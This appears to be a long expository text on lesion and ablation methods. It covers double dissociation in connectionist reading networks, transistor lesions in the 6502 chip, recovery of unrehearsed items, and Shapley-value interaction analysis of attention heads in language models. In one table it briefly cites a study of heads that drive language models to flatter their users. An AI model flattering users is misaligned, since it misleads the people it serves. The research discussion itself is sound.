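Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that produces the same pattern. It reads 40 words by turning letters into meanings and then meanings into sounds. Like the earlier network that made errors resembling deep dyslexia, it has connections that clean up the meanings. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones. Cutting connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, whereas cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

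Concrete words have richer patterns of meaning, which the clean-up connections can complete even from a poor signal. Abstract words have fewer features that reinforce each other, so they depend more on an accurate signal from the letters. Both kinds of word use the clean-up connections and the connections from the letters.

Chance can also produce opposite deficits. Different random lesions to the same pathway in Plaut's network could impair either concrete or abstract words. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett argue that some apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that after a lesion, each of 20 concrete and 20 abstract words has an independent 50% chance of surviving. In about one lesion out of 900, at least ten more concrete than abstract words survive, for example 15 against 5. The reverse is equally common. Among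 1,000 damaged networks, an experimenter should expect about one of each kind, and the two would look like a convincing double dissociation to anyone who didn't see the other networks.

Neuropsychology has a similar problem, since the people with the clearest dissociations become the best known. If someone lost more words of one kind by chance, retesting them on the same words wouldn't reveal this, because the same words would still be missing. Testing them on new words of each kind would reveal it, because the difference would have no reason to recur.

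### Small networks and unequal items

Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied in 1995 that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations if the network is large enough. They removed units or connections, scaled down all the weights, or added noise to them. In large networks, regular items always outlasted irregular ones. Double dissociations appeared in small networks but disappeared as the networks got larger.

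Bullinaria judges whether a network is large enough by checking each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit's total input. Each contribution should be a small fraction of the total, unlike in the fragile network with outgoing weights of 10 and −9. In simulations with ten input and ten output units, many contributions exceeded the total in networks with 30 hidden units, but very few did in networks with 100. Bullinaria concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for learning its task.

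Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result, even though the network has only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer and might seem open to this objection. He disputes how the result is described. He expects damage to different pathways to cause opposite deficits because the two kinds of word depend on the two pathways to different degrees. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a pathway should count as a module.

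Making a network larger does not fully prevent selective deficits either. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones in a network that learned past tenses, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater later found. She had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often during training. Bullinaria reproduced her result by giving some irregular items 20 times the frequency of some regular ones, so he attributes it to frequency. He also reports that a large, fully distributed network can show a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. How quickly each group declined depended on the type of damage.

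Comparisons between patients need the same care. The irregular words that KT has trouble reading differ in frequency as well as regularity from the made-up words that WB has trouble reading, which nobody has seen before. The two cases are still evidence that reading involves more than one process, but they do not show that one process stores whole words and the other applies rules. A network trained on both regular and irregular words can learn to read all of them, and after damage it makes errors like KT's.

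### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Engineers know what every part of a microprocessor does, so they can check the conclusions someone would draw from damaging it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

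Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others stopped none, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. By the usual reasoning, the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be Donkey Kong transistors, those whose removal stopped only Space Invaders would be Space Invaders transistors, and the two groups would form a perfect double dissociation.

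Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 into the leftmost digit of a sum. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts up, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, though a fourth game might need it too. The chip doesn't contain the games, because it reads their instructions from separate memory.

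The double dissociation still supports the conclusion that the two games do not make exactly the same demands on the chip, just as the patients' deficits show that living and nonliving things do not make exactly the same demands on the brain. But for the chip, it would be wrong to infer from these different demands that each task has a dedicated part.

Jonas and Kording note that brains have more redundancy and more specialized regions than this chip, and that after damage one brain region may take over from another. A person who permanently loses an ability has therefore lost something the rest of the brain could not replace, which might make the deficit more informative than a failed game. But experiments on the chip are much cleaner than experiments on a brain, and even the deficits from precisely removing each transistor did not reveal what the transistors do.

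Jonas and Kording tested only whether a game started, so the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary might still matter later in the same game.

### From a deficit to a function

Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering the structure of the mind, and that each case must be judged individually, alongside other evidence. Shallice remained more optimistic. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) used network models of spelling to argue that damage can still be informative about systems whose modules have blurred boundaries. The two positions are compatible if researchers use deficits to test a specific model rather than to infer a list of the system's parts directly.

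A good hypothesis about a transistor in the chip would describe its operation without mentioning the game. If the hypothesis is that the transistor carries a 1 into the leftmost digit, we can predict which sums will come out wrong in any program, including untested ones, but "it is for Donkey Kong" gives us no prediction about a fourth game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more meaningful if the chip could perform one mathematical operation repeatedly, because a failure could then be traced to that operation. They add that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to find behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain.

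In artificial networks, researchers can also trace what activates a part and how the part affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are always active at sentence-ending punctuation. They calculated from the outgoing weights that these neurons raise the probability of most tokens that begin with a capital letter and lower the probability of most others. This is better evidence for a specific function, preparing for a new sentence, than a drop in performance alone would be.

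Another test is to change the part's activation instead of removing it. When Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment activations of positive and negative phrases in Pythia-1.4B, the model's sentiment classification reversed in 53.5% of cases. Adding more of the negative direction to GPT-2 small's activations made its continuation of a film review more negative, and the text stayed coherent. Removing something the model needs for every task could also lower its accuracy on sentiment, but changing its value would be unlikely to turn praise into criticism. These results therefore give stronger evidence than ablation alone that the sentiment direction has a specific function, although the 53.5% reversal rate suggests that sentiment may also affect the output by other routes.

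The French neuron needs similar tests. If it helps the model decide which language a word belongs to, turning it on in English text should make the model read ambiguous words as French, and removing it should hurt the model most on words that French shares with other languages. If it supplies French vocabulary instead, removing it should also hurt the model on words that exist only in French. An average rise in loss, whether 8% or 0.2%, is not enough to tell which role the neuron plays.

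## Recovery of unrehearsed items as a test for shared storage

Retraining a damaged network gave the PDP group stronger evidence for superposed storage than gradual decline did. Hinton and colleagues took the network that had learned random meanings for 20 words and added noise to every connection of its middle units, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained it on most of the words and left out the rest. The omitted words improved too, although the retrained words gave no information about their meanings. They call this spontaneous recovery "a qualitative signature of distributed representations", because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

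Gradual decline cannot distinguish superposed storage from spare copies, or from extended storage in which no two items share weights, but the recovery of unrehearsed items might. If each word has its own weights, whether one or a thousand, retraining on other words never changes them, so a word left out of retraining should stay damaged.

### Retraining on 18 words out of 20

*Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's chapter in the same 1986 volume, reports that the original training took 5,000 sweeps through the words and that the damaged connections had an average strength of 21.5. Noise of up to 2 in either direction lowered accuracy only to 98.0%. To seriously impair the network, Hinton and Sejnowski had to use noise of up to 22, which changed a typical connection's strength by about half.

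| Words retrained | Words omitted | Omitted words correct before | Omitted words correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 with frequent small errors | 30% | 90% |
| 18 | 2 with mostly large errors | 17% | 98% |
| 15 | 5 | – | Slightly worse than before |

The gains in the first two rows are impressive, but Hinton and Sejnowski describe the effect as rather weak and easily masked, and it vanished when they omitted five words instead of two. They had also chosen to omit words that the noise had damaged badly, which left a lot of room for improvement. The noise had left the clean-up connections among the meaning units intact, so a modest repair of the other weights could raise the score a lot.

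### Why relearning is fast

The damaged network also relearned much faster than it had first learned. When its accuracy was about 64% during the original training, 30 more sweeps improved it by less than 10%. After the damage, the same number of sweeps restored most of the lost accuracy. Hinton and Sejnowski found similar recovery curves after setting 20% or 50% of the middle units' weights to zero, and after permanently removing five of the 20 middle units.

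They had predicted this from the shape of the error surface, which is the error as a function of all the weights. This surface tends to contain long ravines with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Initial learning is slow because the network has to travel a long way along the floor. Random noise mostly pushes the weights up the sides, since far more directions lead up the sides than along the floor, and the network comes back down quickly.

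Suppose the error is 50a² + 0.5b², where a and b are the distances of two weights from their best values, and each learning step changes a weight by 0.01 times the slope of the error with respect to that weight. A network partway through its first training might have a = 0 and b = 10, which gives an error of 50. One step lowers it to 49. If noise moves a trained network to a = 1 and b = 1, the error is 50.5, almost the same as in the first case, but one step lowers it to 0.49.

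This example doesn't require shared weights. The weight at distance a could store one item and the weight at distance b another. Fast relearning suggests that the damaged weights are still close to a good solution, whether or not the items share weights, so only the recovery of omitted items is evidence about sharing.

### How an omitted item recovers

Hinton and Plaut, in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), explain the recovery of unrehearsed items with a network of two weights. Suppose item 1 has the input pattern (1, 0) and item 2 has (0.6, 0.8), and noise adds 2 to the first weight and 1 to the second. The output for item 2 is then wrong by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Retraining on item 1 with the delta rule removes the 2 added to the first weight and leaves the second weight unchanged, because its input is zero. The error on item 2 falls to 0.8 without any retraining on item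 2.

With different noise, the same retraining can harm item 2. If the noise is 2 and −1, item 2 starts with an error of 0.4, and retraining on item 1 changes it to −0.8. Over all directions of noise, however, retraining on item 1 helps item 2 about 61% of the time and lowers its average squared error by 36%. The 36% is the square of 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two input patterns.

The same reasoning works for an output unit with N weights. Let v be the noise, written as a list of N numbers. An item with input pattern x then has an output error of v · x, which means multiplying each number in v by the matching number in x and adding up the results. Assume that v and x point in random directions, with average squared lengths V and L. The squared cosines between any direction and N perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/N.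 Before retraining,

expected squared error = VL/N

Now retrain fully on n other items. The delta rule changes the weights only by multiples of the input patterns it is training on. When it finishes, those items have no error, so whatever remains of the noise must be perpendicular to all n patterns. Retraining has therefore removed the noise in n of the N dimensions and left the rest alone, and the average squared length of the noise has fallen to (1 − n/N)V. For an omitted item,

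expected squared error = (1 − n/N)VL/N

Retraining on n random items thus removes a fraction n/N of the expected squared error on an item left out. With 100 weights and 50 retrained items, that is half. (The derivation assumes that the network has at least as many weights as items, so that one set of weights can fit them all.)

Stone and Jupp (2007) prove this result in *Free-Lunch Learning*, which is also their name for the effect. They also prove that the omitted items are always more likely to improve than to get worse. With two weights and random patterns, the probability of improvement is 0.68, and it approaches 1 as the network grows if the numbers of retrained and omitted items grow with it.

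According to the formula, retraining on 90 items removes 90% of the expected squared error on an unrehearsed item in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in one with 1,000. The earlier pattern associator had 50 patterns and 1,000 connections to each output. If it had been trained with the delta rule, retraining on 49 patterns after adding noise would remove only about 5% of the error on the fiftieth. The spare capacity that makes a superposed store tolerate damage also makes recovery hard to detect, so a large network that shows little recovery may still store everything in shared weights.

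The formula does not fit the word network well either. Each meaning unit receives 20 connections from the middle layer, so the formula would predict a 90% reduction in error after retraining on 18 words and 75% after retraining on 15. But performance on the omitted words got worse after retraining on 15. One likely reason is that retraining also changes how the middle units respond to each word, so the meaning units no longer receive the same patterns for the omitted words.

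### Superposed storage without recovery

Stone and Jupp call recovery a necessary consequence of distributed representations, but their proof assumes random input patterns. Hinton and Plaut had already pointed out that recovery disappears when the patterns are orthogonal (at right angles).

The four-weight network for objects A, B and C shows that superposed storage does not guarantee recovery of unrehearsed items. Its weights are −0.25, +0.75, +0.25 and +0.25, and all four are used for all three objects. If noise adds 0.4 to the first weight, the outputs change from −1, +1 and +1 to −0.6, +0.6 and +1.4. Retraining on A and B brings the weights to −0.05, +0.95, +0.25 and +0.25, which corrects the outputs for both, but the output for C is still 1.4. The retraining changed two of the weights that C uses, but the changes cancelled in C's output. Recovery depends on whether the input patterns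 overlap.

Strong overlap between input patterns can instead make recovery look surprisingly large. Hinton and Plaut trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns, then disturbed it by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on only ten of the old pairs, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those ten. The inputs were 0s and 1s, so two random patterns usually had several active units in common. For a linear output unit whose inputs are each active half the time, half of the expected squared error from noise is an offset that affects every item equally. Retraining on a few items removes most of this offset for every item.

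Whether relearning some items helps the others also depends on how the weights were damaged. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) shows that relearning some items makes the others worse if forgetting makes the weights decay towards zero instead of drifting at random. Suppose every weight shrinks by a fraction c. An item left out of retraining, with correct output d, then has an error of size cd. Retraining restores the part of the weights that lies along the retrained patterns, which adds ca to the omitted item's output, where a is the output that the retrained items alone would imply for it. Since the pairs are random, a is as likely to point away from d as towards it, so on average the squared error rises from c²d² to c²(d² + a²).

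Deleting connections at random both weakens every item's signal on average and adds noise. An experimenter who prunes a network and sees no recovery of unrehearsed items may have chosen a kind of damage that hides it.

### Local storage with recovery

Unrehearsed items can also recover in a store with no shared weights if the damage affects a stage that every item passes through. For example, a local store might have one weight each for A, B and C, and multiply every output by a number g, which is normally 1. If damage halves g, the outputs shrink from −1, +1 and +1 to −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. If the store is then retrained on A and B in small steps that can change g as well as the two weights, g will have risen to about 0.89 by the time A and B are right again. The output for C rises with g from 0.5 to about 0.89, so C recovers most of its loss although its weight never changed.

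To control for common stages, the experimenter damages only the connections that might store the items and freezes everything else during retraining. In the example, freezing g at 0.5 forces the weights for A and B to double, and C stays at 0.5. If C still recovers under these conditions, the retraining must have changed weights that C uses.

Hinton and colleagues met half of this condition by adding noise only to the middle units' connections. A word with its own middle unit would have depended on damaged connections that retraining on other words would not have directly repaired. Their result is therefore fairly good evidence for sharing in that network, although they do not report a run with the clean-up connections frozen.

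In a brain or a large model, the experimenter may not know which stages are common. Training a second damaged copy on new items then gives a rough estimate of how much improvement comes from general repair. This comparison needs care because new learning can also revive old items in a superposed store. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) reports such recovery while a network learns an unrelated task, and Stone and Jupp describe it as usually small and transient.

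In the linear network, learning new items brings only a transient recovery of old ones. Learning a new item removes the noise along its input pattern but replaces it with whatever change the new answer requires. If the two are equally large, the expected squared error on old items along this pattern falls by half midway through training, then returns to its starting value. Relearning an old item removes the noise without adding such a change, because the original weights already fit that item. Stone and Jupp prove that relearning old items therefore brings more recovery on average than learning the same number of new ones. The difference between the two recoveries is the part that depends on what the network learned before the damage.

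Omitted items can also improve through generalization, when the retrained items follow a pattern that the omitted ones share. A network that relearns the past tenses of "walk" and "jump" will do better on "talk" even if it was never trained on that verb. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) argues that earlier explanations had not separated generalization from true recovery, which depends on the original learning. Atkins and Murre found recovery without generalization only in networks with hidden units. The amount of recovery also varied with how far the weights moved back towards their old values, as expected if retraining undoes the damage.

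Stone and Jupp's linear network has no hidden units, yet they say it recovers without generalizing. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the items, or the number of items per weight, explain the difference.

People sometimes seem to show the effect too. In an experiment that Stone, Hunkin and Hornby published in 2001, participants learned where the letters were on a nonstandard keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some of the positions brought back others. Stone and Jupp acknowledge that not every study of people has found such recovery. In the keyboard task, someone who has relearned half the positions can also rule out those keys for the remaining letters, which would improve their guesses even if the brain stored each letter's position separately.

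### Language models that relearn a concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained small language models after removing the neurons that seemed to represent a concept. They first trained the models to find and classify names in text, then ranked all neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words. They removed the top half and retrained the models on the same task. The F1 score in the table combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

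| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability when pruned and regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. The concept of place names came back in different parts of the network. Before pruning, the last layer had 22% of the neurons most responsive to place names, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and a layer nearer the middle had the most.

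Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed for relearning, though they caution that the link is loose.

This recovery could mean that the surviving neurons still held traces of the concept, as superposed storage would predict. But the retraining data contained labelled place names throughout, so the models could have learned the concept again. In DistilGPT2, some of the improvement must be new learning, because the model ended up clearly better than before pruning. Removing random neurons from DistilGPT2 also did much more damage than removing the ones ranked highest for place names, so the ranking does not seem to have found the neurons the task depended on most in that model.

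Leaving some place names out of the retraining would not be a conclusive test of shared storage, because place names appear in similar sentences and the model could generalize from the rest. The experiment on the word network avoided this problem by using random pairs, and a language model could likewise learn the telephone numbers of invented people. After damaging the model, the experimenter would retrain it on half of the numbers and test it on the other half. A second copy, treated the same way but never taught the other half, would show how much of any improvement came from guessing. A third copy, retrained on new people with new numbers, would show how much came from repairing something that all the answers needed.

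The third copy may well matter most. Gromov and colleagues' pruned models also regained exam knowledge that was not rehearsed during healing, but healing may only have repaired the pathway a model uses to express what it knows, wherever it stores each fact.

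## Removing parts together to test for integration

Retraining can show whether items share weights, but not whether the parts of a network have separable functions. Parts can be separable even when items share weights. In the pattern associator, every item is spread over all the connections, yet removing two input units changes an output by exactly the sum of their separate contributions. The reverse is also possible. If four units each hold one digit of a lock's code, storage is local, but no unit helps to open the lock without the other three.

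### Near-decomposability and integration

Simon's nearly decomposable systems have stronger interactions within their subsystems than between them. According to a summary of his 1962 essay, *The Architecture of Complexity*, each subsystem behaves almost independently in the short run. For example, in a building with thin partitions inside each flat and thick walls between flats, the rooms of one flat soon reach the same temperature, while heat passes slowly to the neighbours. Someone can therefore predict one flat's temperature over the next hour without measuring the others.

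Bechtel and Richardson's integrated systems are less decomposable, but Bechtel says even their components have "first-order independence". The parts have no separate functions only in the stronger kind of integration.

Removing one part at a time is a poor test of either kind of integration, and a worse one when the system repairs itself. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neuronal systems.

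### Three systems with two parts

Suppose a system has two parts, and its performance is 1 with both and 0 with neither. Either part may be enough by itself (OR), the system may need both (AND), or each part may add one half. Write v for the performance with the named parts present. The interaction between the parts is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none)

| System | v(none) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | Cost of removing one part | Interaction | Shapley value of each part |
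|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The interaction also equals the sum of the two separate losses minus the joint loss. It is negative when removing both parts together causes a greater loss than that sum, and positive when it causes a smaller one.

Removing a single part reduces performance by different amounts in the three systems, but each result has other possible explanations. A part may be idle, rather than backed up by a substitute, if removing it has no effect, and a part whose removal eliminates performance may do the whole task alone.

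The last column gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings. The method starts with no parts, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the performance. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the OR system, whichever part comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages one half. In the AND system, the part added second contributes the 1 instead, so the averages are the same.

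These values are fair in that they add up to the system's performance and give interchangeable parts equal shares, but they don't show how the parts work together. Let a and b be 1 when a part is present and 0 when it is missing. The OR system's performance is a + b − ab, and the AND system's is ab. The Shapley value divides the joint term ab equally between the two parts, so each OR part gets 1 − ½ = ½ and each AND part also gets ½.

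*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates the value with an orchestra. Each string player has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, although their values can add up to a large total. The value is a single number for the whole performance, so it doesn't indicate when a player contributes.

### Predicting the lesions nobody made

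In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) developed this idea into a method for analysing many lesions at once. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys, and to experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them. For systems with more than two parts, they defined the interaction between two parts as their average contribution when added together, minus the average contribution of each while the other is missing. With only two parts, this definition reduces to the formula above.

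Testing every combination of present and missing parts in a system with n parts takes 2^n experiments, which is about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) avoided testing every combination by measuring some and predicting the rest.

One of Kaufman and colleagues' datasets came from worms whose sensory neurons other researchers had destroyed with a laser. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 combinations, of which 31 had been tested. Their predictions explained 65–80% of the variance in measurements they had held back. The ASE pair contributed most to finding all four chemicals analysed, and the ASH pair made the worms worse at it on average. The interaction between ASE and ASH was negative for three of the chemicals. Kaufman and colleagues argue that prediction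 errors tend to cancel in a Shapley value, because it averages over many combinations. This argument is weaker for an interaction, which is a difference between such averages and may be small compared with their errors.

The other dataset covered five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. Kaufman and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 combinations and summarized the whole set in a short formula, where each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if deleted:

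survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

With everything intact, survival is 1. Deleting RAD24 lowers it by 0.47, deleting REV3 lowers it by 0.61, and deleting both lowers it by 0.88. The separate losses add up to 1.08, which is 0.20 more than the loss from deleting both, so the interaction is +0.20. RAD18 multiplies everything else, so the cells cannot repair this damage without it. The fifth gene contributed too little to appear.

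These genes depend heavily on each other for the result, yet they have separate, known jobs. REV3 encodes an enzyme that copies DNA, and RAD18 helps to modify the ring-shaped protein that holds such enzymes on the DNA.

### A second lesion that undoes the first

Researchers have found in cats, and later in people, that a second brain lesion can partly or completely reverse the deficit caused by a first, which is called the Sprague effect. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports the same effect in a network of 19 neurons that had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

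Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed neurons and connections one at a time. The most damaging connection to lose was the one from neuron 0 to itself. But removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections, including this one, made little difference.

The explanation is that neuron 0 stands for taking no action. An input neuron excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, the input drives neuron 0 until it wins the competition with the other actions, so the player stops moving and gets shot. Removing the input as well restores the performance. Simplified to 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing, the results are:

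| Loop | Input | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 0 |
| Present | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as in the AND system. But the loop and the input do not produce anything together. The network needs the loop only because the input is there, so a positive interaction does not show that two parts work together.

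In this simplified version, the Shapley value is +0.5 for the loop and −0.5 for the input. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise found a high value for the real loop and a negative one for the real input, although removing the input alone did no harm. They found that neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron, and concluded that single lesions give biased results.

Calling single lesions "biased" seems too strong. When a network of 19 neurons is built up one neuron at a time, about half are missing at a typical step, so the Shapley value mostly describes what a neuron does in heavily damaged networks. A single lesion measures a neuron's importance in a nearly intact network, so it is the better guide to whether the working network needs neuron 0.

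### Groups of heads in language models

The backups in GPT-2 small are the clearest example of a negative interaction in a language model. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and eight backups together, which lowered the gap between the two names' scores by 1.30. The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time added up to only 0.67. Removing a random set of eleven heads together did about as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

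*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a large positive interaction in the same model. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit for the name task lowered the gap by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the second removal partly undid the damage from the first, as in the Space Invaders network. The other heads help while the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

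They also measured interactions between pairs of heads in the circuit. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, and others use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had a positive interaction, as expected if the second kind depends on the first. Some backups had the negative interactions expected of substitutes. Removing one backup reduced performance by only 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Removing any of three others, which behave like name movers, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so a head that does a similar job to another does not necessarily compensate for its loss.

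Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 experiments, and testing larger groups takes far more. Another method needs only two experiments per head: one removes the head from a normal run, and the other runs the model on a changed prompt and restores only that head's normal output. In an OR system, restoring any one part fully restores the behavior, and removing one has no effect. In an AND system, the reverse is true. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored one of the name movers, the gap rose by 2.58, but removing that head lowered it by only 0.29. The difference, −2.28, is the interaction between this head and all the routes around it. It does not identify which other heads are involved.

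Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the same contrast to sort the connections in GPT-2's circuits. They classed connections that matter only on removal as AND, those that matter only on restoration as OR, and those that matter in both tests as additive. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. The second removal added little damage for AND connections but a lot for additive ones. For OR connections, a single removal had little effect. The sorting partly guarantees these results because it already used the effect of removing each connection.

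OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. Strong interactions in this circuit therefore follow the division of labour among the heads. The proportions of the three connection types are less informative than this pattern, because they depended on the method Chen and colleagues used to find the circuit.

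### One word for opposite findings

Researchers disagree about which sign of interaction to call synergy. Kaufman and colleagues, like Fakhar and Hilgetag, call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, reverses the labels. It reports "redundancy" between attention heads and MLP neurons in one model because removing both had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of language models that flatter their users, calls two heads "synergistic" because removing both had more effect than the sum.

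The reversed labels describe the damage and not the functions. If two parts work in series, removing either one already breaks the chain, so their damage overlaps. If they are substitutes, their functions overlap, and serious damage appears only when both are gone. Putting the results on one scale avoids the confusion:

| Removed together | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
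| Name movers and backups, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.30 | −0.63 |
| Name-task circuit and all other heads, GPT-2 small | 6.19 | 3.68 | +2.5 |
| Heads and MLP neurons, a medical model | 7.6 | 5.8 | +1.8 |
| Two heads involved in flattery | 0.018 | 0.032 | −0.014 |

On this scale, the medical model's supposedly redundant parts resemble an AND system, and the supposedly synergistic flattery heads resemble an OR system. The medical result comes from one measurement that nobody has repeated.

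A positive interaction can also arise because performance cannot fall below a floor. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that in four models, the separate effects of removing five induction heads and removing the rest of a larger group of heads added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. If each removal alone destroys 70% of an ability, the two together cannot destroy 140%. The combined effect would then be smaller than the sum, which would look like an AND pattern even if the two sets of heads worked independently.

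### Synergy without removals

A third meaning of synergy, from information theory, is information that two parts provide together and neither provides alone, as with the secret bit split into two shares. Researchers can estimate it from a network's activity without removing any parts.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while language models generated 100 tokens, then estimated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. The middle layers had the most synergistic pairs, and the early and late layers had the most redundant ones. In a Pythia model, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. They compare it with the human brain, where synergy is highest in regions associated with complex thought.

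They then tested whether the models relied on the synergistic heads. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

These experiments show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that they are integrated. Testing for integration would require comparing joint removals with single ones. Depth may also explain part of the result, because the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers while the random heads came from the whole model. A fairer comparison would use heads from the same layers that are less synergistic. The size of a head's output is also a poor measure of what it passes on.

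Measuring only pairs can also miss synergy among larger groups. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that a full analysis of all units is intractable, so claims of emergence rest on pairs. If a secret is split into ten shares that reveal it together, but any nine reveal nothing, no pair will show synergy about the secret.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined groups of three heads in the early layers of three models and found redundancy in every one, but it used an approximation instead of removing heads. For pairs, the approximation makes the measure equal to mutual information, which can never be negative, so the positive values the paper found for every pair were guaranteed.

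### Scale and replacement values

Even with complete data, the interaction depends on how the experimenter measures performance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each of two parts adds 3 logits to the right one, and the answers are level without them. In logits, the parts do not interact at all. Converting the same results to probabilities or odds changes this:

| Scale | v(none) | v(one part) | v(both) | Interaction |
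|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.9975 | −0.41 |
| Odds | 1 | 20 | 403 | +364 |

The same two parts can look independent, redundant or strongly cooperative, depending on the measurement scale and the starting point. If the right answer begins 6 logits behind and each part adds 3 logits, its probability is 0.0025 with neither part, 0.047 with either one and 0.5 with both. The interaction in probability is then +0.41, so the parts look strongly cooperative.

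Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. If each part improves performance whether or not the other is present, the scores can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that the effects add up. No such rescaling exists if a part helps when the other is present and does harm when the other is missing. The heads outside the name-task circuit, on average, help when the circuit is present and do harm when it is missing. One of the backups does the reverse. Removing it improved the intact model's performance by 0.36, but reduced performance by 0.24 once the name movers were gone. Reversals like these are better evidence of real dependence than the size of an interaction on one scale.

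The measured interaction also depends on the replacement value. Suppose an output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. If the experimenter replaces each with zero, the interaction is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. If they replace each with half its value, it is 6 − 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5, so halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter.

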